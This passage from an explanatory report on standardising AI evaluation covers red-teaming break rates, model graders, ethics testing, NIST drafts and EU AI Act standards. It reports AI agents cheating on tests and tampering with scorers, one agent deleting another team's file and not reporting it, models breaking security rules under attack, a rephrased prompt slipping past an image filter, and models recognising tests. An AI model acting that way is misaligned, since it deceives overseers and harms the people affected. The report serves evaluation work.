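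Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, because a model that used the engine 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. But the change from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. A tester using the first prompt would conclude that the model cheats every time, while a tester using the second would conclude that it follows the rules. Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. A standard test for cheating would therefore have to specify how to word the rules.

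### Red teaming

Organisers of a red-teaming exercise first list the behaviours that a system should refuse, such as giving one patient another's medical records. They then choose the attackers and decide what the attackers may know and do. The attackers try to make the system misbehave, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. The usual result is a break rate, the share of attempts that succeeded.

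In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held a month-long public challenge. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). The Decoder reported that every system nonetheless broke its own security rules at some point. Towards AI's *Actual status of AI agents safety* reports that attackers broke nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

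The number of attempts matters because even a small chance of a break adds up over repeated attempts. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, break rates ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant, with an overall rate of 2.8%. The table shows the chance of at least one break if every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Break rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
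|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A regulator who allowed ten attempts would probably pass the most resistant model, and one who allowed 1,000 would almost certainly fail it.

The attackers' skill is harder to standardise than the number of attempts. The 4,508 participants in the November challenge averaged about 1,260 attempts each, but only 26% achieved a break. Some of the others may have given up early. Even so, a laboratory that hired beginners would probably report a lower break rate than one that hired experts. A committee could make results more repeatable by prescribing a fixed set of attacks, but developers would soon train their models to resist those attacks.

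A standard would also have to define what counts as an attempt. In its November figures, Gray Swan counts each user message as one attempt. For the 2025 challenge, Towards AI gives success rates of 7.0% to 17.1% across the four categories of behaviour. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category, so these figures must use a different count from the one behind the overall rate of 3.4%.

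### Grading by a model

If people spent one minute judging each of the 5.7 million attempts in the November challenge, they would need 95,000 hours. Testers therefore often use a language model as the grader:

1. Experts write a rubric and mark a sample of answers by hand.
2. The tester gives the grader the rubric, the question and the answer. For an agent, the grader gets a record of everything the agent did.
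3. The grader returns a score, or a verdict such as "cheated".
4. The tester compares the grader's verdicts with the experts' and revises the instructions if they disagree too often.
5. The grader marks the remaining answers.

A grader's mistakes affect some models more than others. Suppose a grader misses 20% of cheating and wrongly reports cheating in 2% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, the measured rate will be about 2.6%, more than three times too high. If a model cheats in 62.8% of runs, the measured rate will be too low, at about 51%. False alarms raise the measured rate most for well-behaved models because nearly all their runs are honest.

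A standard would have to specify the grader's version and instructions, the sample that experts mark by hand, and how often the grader may disagree with the experts. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a random sample of 200 runs will contain only about two cheats, which is too few to show how many the grader misses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its grader against examples of cheating that people had already identified. It still treats its results as lower bounds because the grader may have missed some cases. Every model in the study tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

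The choice of detection method also affects how much cheating a tester finds. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. It looked for cheating by running tests that the agents hadn't seen, asking a language model to judge, and checking whether the agents had edited the test files. An agent that copies the expected answers into its program leaves the test files alone, so a tester who checked only for edits would miss the cheating. The paper compared the methods with human review and found the language-model judge highly effective in clear-cut cases. However, two laboratories are most likely to disagree about borderline cases.

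Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human reviewers and model judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark avoids the need for either by planting opportunities to cheat in coding tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them. This gives testers a reliable oracle for the planted cheats, though an agent could still find a shortcut nobody foresaw.

### Ethics testing

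In *Ethics Testing*, Tan, Wang and Li (2026) try to derive tests directly from ethics principles. They propose turning each of the 17 principles that Corrêa and colleagues identified into a set of criteria. For "do no harm", the criteria come from an existing classification of harmful content with 13 subcategories, such as threats of violence and scams. The tester collects keywords for each subcategory and inserts them into harmless prompts according to fixed rules. In this form of metamorphic testing, adding a harmful keyword should always make the system give a warning.

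Tan and colleagues tried the idea in five small case studies. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, to rename part of a program with a phrase about killing someone with a knife, and it did so without a warning. When they asked it to put the phrase into text that the program displays, it warned them but still made the change. Microsoft's image generator gave a warning when they asked for a father violently hitting a boy, but produced a violent picture without one when the prompt said that the father "hits a ball then hits a boy".

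They also describe four obstacles to this kind of testing:

- **Understanding:** ethicists, social scientists and software engineers have different ideas of what ethics requires.
- **Quality measures:** none of the eight characteristics they list from the software quality model ISO/IEC 25010 deals directly with ethics.
- **Coverage:** testers have no agreed way to tell whether they have tried enough kinds of harm.
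- **Oracle:** a system may produce text, images and a warning together, and testers have no agreed rule for judging the combination.

ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI, does include ethical risk, but without a formula for measuring it, so the second obstacle remains.

The oracle in Tan and colleagues' own method is weak. If a warning counts as a pass, a system can pass by adding a warning to every answer, or by giving a warning and then producing the harmful content. The keyword may also be harmless in context, as when programmers write about "killing" a process. The case studies rely on individual examples, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

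A standard based on this method would have to specify the keywords, the rules for inserting them and the number of runs. It would also need harmless prompts to identify systems that warn too often. With ten keywords for each subcategory, five ways of inserting them and five runs of each prompt, a test would take 3,250 runs. A laboratory could easily do this, but a committee would probably find it harder to agree on the keywords and on which responses are acceptable.

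### Could a second laboratory reproduce Gray Swan's results?

One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker tests whether agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table shows some of the results for the 20 models Gray Swan tested.

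| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If the true rates for the first and last models are 0.8% and 62.8%, about ten runs of each would usually be enough to show a difference. Much more testing is needed to tell 0.8% from 4.1%. The number of independent runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

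*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.008 and *p*₂ = 0.041, the answer is about 340.

Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the leading models is uncertain. A score of 4.1% shows that at least some scenarios did not have one variant and five runs. If they all had, each model would have had 125 runs, so one cheat would give a score of 0.8%, five would give 4.0% and six would give 4.8%.

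The runs are also not fully independent. A model that cheats once in a scenario is likely to cheat there again, so repeating the scenario adds less information than trying a new one. If results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, 340 runs spread over 25 scenarios give only about as much information as 71 independent runs about how the model will behave in new scenarios. More repeats of the same 25 scenarios cannot raise that number above 83 (25 ÷ 0.3). Comparing two models on the same scenarios recovers some of the lost precision, but a more reliable ranking probably needs more scenarios.

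Besides the number of runs, a second laboratory would need:

- the scenarios, including the files and programs in each environment;
- the agents' instructions, tools and time limits;
- the exact version, host and settings of each model;
- the definition of cheating, and the grader that applies it;
- the rules for handling runs that crash and for calculating the average.

The method of averaging can change the result a lot. Gray Swan reports the mean of the rates for the 25 scenarios, so each scenario counts equally. Suppose an agent cheats in all 20 runs of one scenario and never cheats in the other 24, which have five runs each. The mean rate is 4%, but the agent cheated in 20 of 140 runs, or 14%.

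Test results also depend on how cheating is defined. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. Under that definition, deleting the other team's file would count only if the instructions had put that file off limits.

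Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is the biggest obstacle to repeating its tests exactly. It publishes results for each model and environment, so outsiders can check some of its calculations but can't rerun the scenarios. Gray Swan could share the scenarios with another laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, or that laboratory could write its own to the same specification and see whether the models ranked in a similar order. An outside check would be useful partly because Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

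The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that recent models often recognise that they are being tested. This makes test results a weaker guide to how they behave in ordinary use. The International Network recommends that testers report any remarks that suggest a model has recognised a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

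### The standards in progress

In June 2026, ISO listed four SC 42 projects that bear directly on these techniques.

| Document | Subject | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Preparatory |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that turn a text prompt into text | Preparatory |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Overview of benchmarking for quality characteristics | Approved and awaiting publication |
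| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems | Committee draft, comments closed |

None of the titles in ISO's list mentions AI agents.

The benchmarking overview is a Technical Report, so it will contain no requirements. The red-teaming document will give guidance for all types of AI system. ISO/IEC say it will cover terms, objectives, and how to plan an exercise, carry it out and report the findings. Because its scope is so broad, the document is unlikely to specify how many attempts attackers must make or how skilled they must be, though it could require organisers to report both. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025, so its 36-month limit may run out in April 2028.

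The text-to-text document comes closest to a general method for testing chatbots. In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the testing company SGS says it expects the document to combine quality assessment, including safety, with methods such as red teaming, and to give guidance on analysing and documenting results. ISO/IEC 23282 is further along in development, but its title suggests that it deals with accuracy. Accuracy tests wouldn't flag a correct answer that helps someone commit fraud.

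In the United States, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established. The International Network's guide, published in July, still refers to the initial draft.

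On 24 November, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. It is about testing how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task, compared with other help such as an internet search. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses for advanced AI.

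## The US draft standard that leaves test methods open

NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift each deal with one kind of evaluation. NIST is also preparing a more general text, which it wants to propose as an international standard for testing and evaluating all kinds of AI. NIST does not plan to prescribe test methods in this text.

### The 2019 plan and its tools

In February 2019, an executive order required a plan for the US government's work on AI standards. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), submitted that August, named nine areas that needed standards. Trustworthiness, which included accuracy, safety and explainability, was the only one with no published standards. SC 42 had published three documents by then, all on big data.

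NIST wrote that "standards flow from principles" and that the first step was broad agreement on a core set of AI principles. Commenters agreed that standards had to take account of ethics, but NIST wasn't clear on how they should do so, or whether the science was good enough.

The plan also listed tools to accompany the standards, and most of them now exist in some form. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST's AITE programme has exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NIST (2026) has also built a copy of an office software suite, filled with thousands of realistic files, where researchers test AI agents by trying to hijack them.

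| Tool on the 2019 list | An example from 2019 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | ImageNet, with 14 million labelled images | Six SC 42 documents on data quality; exclusive NIST test data in selected areas |
| Metrics | Precision and recall | Formulas in ISO/IEC TS 4213; measures for the AI quality model still in preparation |
| Benchmarks | MLPerf, on the speed of machine-learning hardware and software | In wide use for language models; SC 42's overview awaiting publication in June |
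| Testbeds | An industry testbed for maintenance and energy use in buildings | NIST's simulated office for agents |
| Testing methodologies | NIST's tests for emergency-response robots | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which leaves the choice of methods to the tester |

Researchers can use a new benchmark the day someone releases it, so testing tools arrived faster than standards. Buyers still lack an agreement on which tools to use for a given product.

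### How a zero draft becomes a standard

In March 2025, NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are complete proposals for standards that it hands to a standards body. According to NIST, people kept raising two problems. AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of experts help to write them. Solving both at once is hard because consulting more people usually takes more time. NIST's answer is to do much of the consulting before the formal process starts:

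1. NIST asks for suggestions and chooses a topic.
2. It publishes an outline and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST offered four topics and chose two, testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. It will submit the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the US committee that takes part in SC 42. NIST acknowledges that INCITS/AI may not put the draft forward and that SC 42 may not accept it. If both do, NIST will have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

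NIST wants zero drafts to be as thorough as possible, but it has promised only a general framework for testing. The main text will define concepts, explain how they relate, and give guidance on the processes an organisation needs. One appendix will contain worked examples, and another will list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses.

### The concept map

People who work on AI often use the same word for different activities. NIST wants one set of terms that also fits other fields, and it arranges the four main terms as follows.

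| Term | Place in the map | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The general term | Finding out whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, using a documented method |
| Verification | An evaluation with one goal | Checking that a system meets its specification |
| Validation | An evaluation with another goal | Checking that a system meets the needs of its intended use |
| Testing | One method of evaluation | Measuring defined characteristics by a strict, repeatable procedure |

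An evaluator could also interview users to find out what they need and then run a benchmark based on those needs. Red teaming is harder to classify. If the attackers improvise, it would probably count as evaluation but not as testing, because nobody could repeat the procedure exactly.

Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts over two million public AI models, commented that AI evaluation goes beyond these four activities and includes, for example, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The map can include both, since NIST uses "evaluation" as the general term. But the draft's title lists testing, evaluation, verification and validation side by side, which makes them look like four separate activities.

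### A hospital buys a triage model

The distinctions are easy to apply when a client writes a specification and a firm builds to it, but harder when a hospital buys a finished model that sorts emergency patients by urgency and the vendor won't share the training data.

The vendor might promise in its specification that the model flags at least 95% of urgent patients. The vendor can verify this with records it kept out of training. The hospital can repeat the check only if it knows what the vendor meant by "urgent". The hospital can't verify a promise about the training data, such as a promise that a tenth of the records came from children, because it can't count those records.

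The hospital can validate the model without the training data. It could run the model on the next 2,000 patients without showing staff the results, then ask doctors to decide afterwards which patients were urgent. New patients are better than old records because the vendor may have trained the model on a regional database that included those records.

Suppose the doctors judge 100 patients urgent, and the model flags 92 of them along with 190 of the other 1,900. The 95% interval for the share of urgent patients it finds is about 85% to 96%, so the vendor's claim could be true. But two-thirds of the flagged patients are not urgent, and a busy department might find the model useless. If the specification didn't mention false alarms, the model could pass verification and fail validation.

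Comparing the figure of 92 out of 100 with the vendor's 95% is part of verification, and comparing it with what the hospital needs is part of validation. The two terms describe what the evaluator wants to know, so a vendor who calls a model "validated" hasn't told the buyer how many patients were in the trial or who decided which of them were urgent.

The trial also wouldn't show what happens when nurses see the model's advice. They might stop checking patients it hasn't flagged, and the eight it missed could then wait longer than they do now. The hospital would have to watch or interview the nurses to find out. NIST's map is useful here because it treats observation and interviews as part of evaluation.

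The missing training data still matters for rare cases. If the vendor's records included few pregnant women, the model may assess them poorly, and 2,000 patients may include only one or two pregnant women who need urgent care. The vendor could help by describing the data without handing it over. NIST's other zero draft covers such descriptions and lists the information a developer should or could publish about a model or dataset.

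### Why NIST leaves the methods out

NIST argues that the standard should help organisations choose their own methods. Its case has four premises.

The first is that AI systems are hard to separate into components that testers can check individually, and those components may come from several companies. A model's developer rarely knows how a hospital will use it, while the hospital lacks the developer's technical knowledge. People also affect how a system performs, so one that does well in the laboratory may do badly on a ward.

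This is a good argument against relying on tests of components, but a weaker one against prescribing tests of the finished product. The helmet laboratory drops the whole helmet, and the hospital's trial didn't require anyone to look inside the model. A tester can't try every situation in which the product may be used, but a standard can specify how to choose a sample of them.

NIST's second premise, that results are usually probabilities, is right, but it seems to be a reason to prescribe more. When results vary by chance, two laboratories need the same rules for sample size and margins of error. SC 42 has already written some of these rules for classifiers.

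The third is that many goals are hard to turn into measurements. NIST's example is user satisfaction. An organisation can break it down into figures that software collects, or keep it general and survey users. The figures are easier to reproduce but may miss part of what satisfaction means. NIST expects that some heavily debated goals, including some related to ethical behaviour, may never be possible to evaluate fully.

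This premise is strongest for ethics principles. Some fairness criteria can't all be met at once, so better measurement won't always produce agreement. The premise is much weaker when applied to the share of urgent patients a model finds.

The last premise is that the field is moving too fast for specific technical standards. NIST's work on agents gives this some support. NIST found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, so it built a system that searches for new attacks. A standard with a fixed list of attacks would have the same weakness, and that weakness would grow as the list aged.

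NIST's framework lets organisations decide how to test both for attacks on agents, which are changing quickly, and for fairness, where people disagree about values. This could be temporary for attacks, since the pace of change is a reason to wait. The dispute over fairness may be no easier to settle in ten years, so a committee would need another way to proceed, such as requiring companies to report several measures.

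### What the commenters wanted

TechNet (2025), which lobbies for technology companies, welcomed NIST's decision not to mandate methods. That suits its members, many of whom already have their own methods. But TechNet also asked for a standard library of metrics with exact mathematical definitions, because it is not enough to say a model should be "robust" or "fair". Companies would choose the metrics from this library that suited their product, and buyers could compare the results.

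The request points to the main weakness of a framework without methods. One triage vendor might define urgent patients as those who went to intensive care within a day, and report that its model finds 95% of them. Another might define them as those who needed a doctor within ten minutes, and report 88%. Both could follow NIST's framework, which would have them explain how they defined and measured urgency. The hospital would then learn that the two figures aren't comparable, but not which model was better.

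A library would help only partly, because a formula for recall doesn't define which patients are urgent. Specialists in emergency medicine would have to agree on that definition, and it doesn't belong in a standard for all kinds of AI.

TechNet also wanted NIST to move red teaming from the appendix into the main text and make it a core step for high-risk systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents American businesses, asked for the same change. All eight of the Chamber's recommendations also appear in TechNet's letter, often in similar words, so the two letters are weak evidence of independent support.

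The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by developers of the most advanced AI, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models because they can do things that nobody thought to test for. It contrasted them with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. It is relatively easy to specify how to test the X-ray model because its range of inputs and outputs is limited and people understand its risks well.

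The Forum makes a sound argument, but it also recommended its own reports as a basis for the guidance. Its members have more experience of testing these models than almost anyone, and they would benefit from a standard based on practices they already follow. The Forum also asked NIST to clarify whether the draft covers conformity assessment. This matters to buyers because a developer can change a test while using it to improve a product, but an assessor should not change it while deciding whether the product passes.

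Outsiders can at least criticise a framework that is published without metrics. The White House has a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which it said it had finalised in August 2026. It didn't disclose the document or the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Companies might get consistent results from an undisclosed framework, but a hospital couldn't use it to compare two products.

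### Could NIST prescribe some methods now?

A committee can publish a Technical Specification for a method that is still changing and revise the specification later, as SC 42 is doing with its formulas for classifiers. In 2019, NIST called regular review and updating key to keeping standards in line with technology. NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift show that it can also write about particular methods.

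But voluntary guidance is easier to replace than a standard. Once a contract or law refers to a standard, people may keep using the old version for years. NIST warned in 2019 that premature standards can hold back innovation and that late ones may fail because companies have already settled on something else. Revision works best for parts that change slowly, such as how to report a margin of error, and works badly for a list of attacks.

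Some test methods are already mature enough to standardize. NIST accepts that there are well-established ways of testing supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A triage model could well use this kind of learning. NIST has also written detailed tests for a narrower type of product, emergency-response robots. These tests measure what each robot can do so that buyers can compare robots, and in 2019 the standards body ASTM International was turning them into standards.

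Much of the new draft's vagueness comes from its scope. NIST wants one text for every sector and every type of AI, so the text can't be more detailed than the least mature type allows. NIST also adjusted the draft's topics to avoid duplicating existing projects, and SC 42 already has documents on classifiers and robustness. That is a fair reason not to repeat their formulas, but the draft could still require makers of classifiers to use them, because its list of binding references can include existing ISO documents.

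The four premises therefore justify not prescribing one set of test methods for all AI, but they give no reason to treat a triage model and a general-purpose agent as equally hard to test.

### Where the draft stands

NIST released the testing outline on 29 July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). Dunietz, who leads NIST's group for AI standards and guidelines, said in a 2026 presentation, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, that NIST was working on the full text. In May 2026, NIST announced a task group for the testing draft within its AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency. A second group is to identify gaps in evaluation methods.

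The documentation draft moved faster than the testing draft. NIST published its full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in July and took comments until 16 September. It was the first draft from the pilot, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). On 30 July, NIST still listed the testing draft as an outline, and it appears not to have published a full version by early December, 16 months after the outline.

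It is probably easier to agree on what a developer should write down about a model than on how to evaluate it. The same headings can apply to a triage model and a chatbot, even if the content under them is very different.

In the meantime, NIST published another general text on evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), as a draft on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework gives organisations more help with planning, but two hospitals that follow it could still build different tests for the same triage model.

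NIST also asked readers to comment on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so the terms that were supposed to be the draft's main contribution were still open to change a year after the outline. The name of the technology has also become less certain. President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NIST's newer documents refer to "SI". SC 42's documents still use "AI", so a draft meant for that committee would presumably have to use it too.

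NIST hopes a well-developed proposal will shorten the formal process. If SC 42 approved a project in mid-2027, the project would have until mid-2030 to reach the approval stage under the usual 36-month limit. Starting with a nearly finished text could save much of that time if the national bodies don't reopen questions NIST has already discussed with its commenters.

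## The European AI Act and its delayed standards

NIST's drafts are voluntary, so companies can carry on while they wait for the final texts. A delay in standards has legal consequences in the EU, where the AI Act places duties on the makers of high-risk systems and legislators expected harmonised standards to explain how to fulfil those duties. Most of the standards are still unfinished, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties by a year or more.

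### What the Act leaves to standards

The Act lists high-risk uses, including analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

Some of the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 come close to describing a test. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that puts a system on the market) to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act gives no metric or number for either requirement.

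Legislators left this gap on purpose. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and delegated the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry.

A provider can show that its system meets the law without using harmonised standards, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

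Missing standards can also make an outside assessment compulsory. A company that sells software that identifies people from a distance by their faces can assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are rules the Commission can write when harmonised standards are missing. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), some makers of regulated products face a similar condition.

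### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
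| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The delay becomes law; CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The European Commission first requested standards 14 months before the final Act, so JTC 21 started work on standards for a law that could still change. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

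In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already active in the committee. The group was to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the wider working groups for final comments. This plan, together with the option of skipping the final vote, was supposed to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

The Commission didn't rely on that target, and the following month it proposed the delay that became Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union gave two main reasons in the preamble: the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

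According to the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament took its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The official text is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) gives the adoption date as 29 May, which appears to be a mistake.

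The duties will start on the new dates even if the draft standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.

The delay also affects products that go on sale before the new dates. If a company first sells a CV-screening system to private employers in November 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model after 2 December without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches a similar system in January 2028 has to meet all of them. Providers that often retrain their models may lose this exemption sooner, but the regulation doesn't say how much retraining counts as a significant change.

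### The first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard gained special legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

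EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it covers how providers organise their work. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment in October 2025, defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001 also takes customers' expectations into account. The final edition may differ in places.

The draft's testing clause is stricter than much of what SC 42 has published. The provider must test every AI system that its quality system covers and finish validating each one before putting it on the market. The table compares the clause with the six things a test standard has to specify.

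| What has to be fixed | The October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Object tested | Each AI system |
| Property | Whatever the provider's specification says, including accuracy and robustness |
| Procedure | The provider writes one that others can reproduce, and states the test conditions |
| Metric | The provider chooses |
| Acceptance threshold | The provider sets numerical limits, ranges or another measure that someone can verify |
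| Report | Written evidence of the results, the conclusions and any action needed |

The provider's requirements for a system must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another, and possible to verify or validate. Requirements could conflict if a provider wants its hiring software to have both equal error rates and equal selection rates across groups, because the software usually can't achieve both.

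The draft also covers systems that keep learning after release. A provider can describe the expected changes in advance, along with the tests and limits for each one. This is a sensible way to deal with test results going out of date, because the provider decides what would count as a failure before the change is made.

The draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, so it doesn't refer providers to any compulsory test method. For accuracy testing, it cites another draft, prEN 18229-2, for "further information", but providers don't have to follow it.

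The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers only the parts of the Act listed in an annex to the draft: most of Article 17 on quality management, Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation. A provider that follows the standard therefore gets no presumption that its system is accurate, robust or free of unwanted bias.

### The drafts that are still missing

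Other standards cover those properties. The table lists the main ones that CEN-CENELEC described in the draft, with their latest publicly reported status. In October 2026, European Parliament Research classed every standard except EN 18286 as still in development.

| Document | Subject | Articles of the Act | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
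| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Supports 10 | Open for public comment since October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Supports 15 | In development |
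| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language processing | Supports 15 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Supports 12 | Awaiting its final vote in June 2026 |

The most important of these for testing are prEN 18229-2 and the two documents on computer vision and language processing. They may specify how to measure accuracy. The bias draft, as Napolitano described it, lets providers choose the fairness metric.

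EN 18286 took about nine months to go from public comment to publication, and its citation took effect 11 weeks later. If another standard's draft that opened for comment in October 2026 moves at the same pace, CEN and CENELEC will publish it around July 2027 and the Commission will cite it around October. Providers of hiring software would then have about two months to adapt before their duties begin. Skipping the final vote would save some time, but many objections during public comment could easily cause a longer delay.

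The regulation has also added to the backlog. The Commission must now ask for further standards that help companies meet the AI Act and EU product-safety laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, but it has cited only one so far.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard for AI, had been available since December 2023. Adopting it whole would have been the quickest way to cover one of the ten areas, but the European Commission rejected the standard because its goals and definitions don't match the quality management that the Act requires.

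In a presentation for a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with existing standards and found nothing in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The European draft sets deadlines of two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths, and 15 days for other serious incidents. BSI also noted that organisations can choose which ISO/IEC 42001 controls to apply. BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains from a new standard, but anyone with the texts can check the comparison.

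ISO and IEC have built further documents around 42001, and people can easily mistake them for standards that test AI.

| Document | Who uses it | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Running an AI management system | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations against 42001 | How to carry out those audits | Published 2025 |
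| ISO/IEC 42007 | People who design conformity assessment schemes for AI | How to put a scheme together | Draft |
| EN 18286 | Providers under the AI Act | Quality management for legal compliance | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates from different auditors more comparable, but the auditors still examine the organisation rather than its products. The draft 42007, on conformity assessment schemes, could matter more for products. Such a scheme sets out what to assess, how, and who may do it, and it can include product tests. Anyone designing a scheme for hiring software would still have to find those tests elsewhere.

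### Does a good process lead to a good product?

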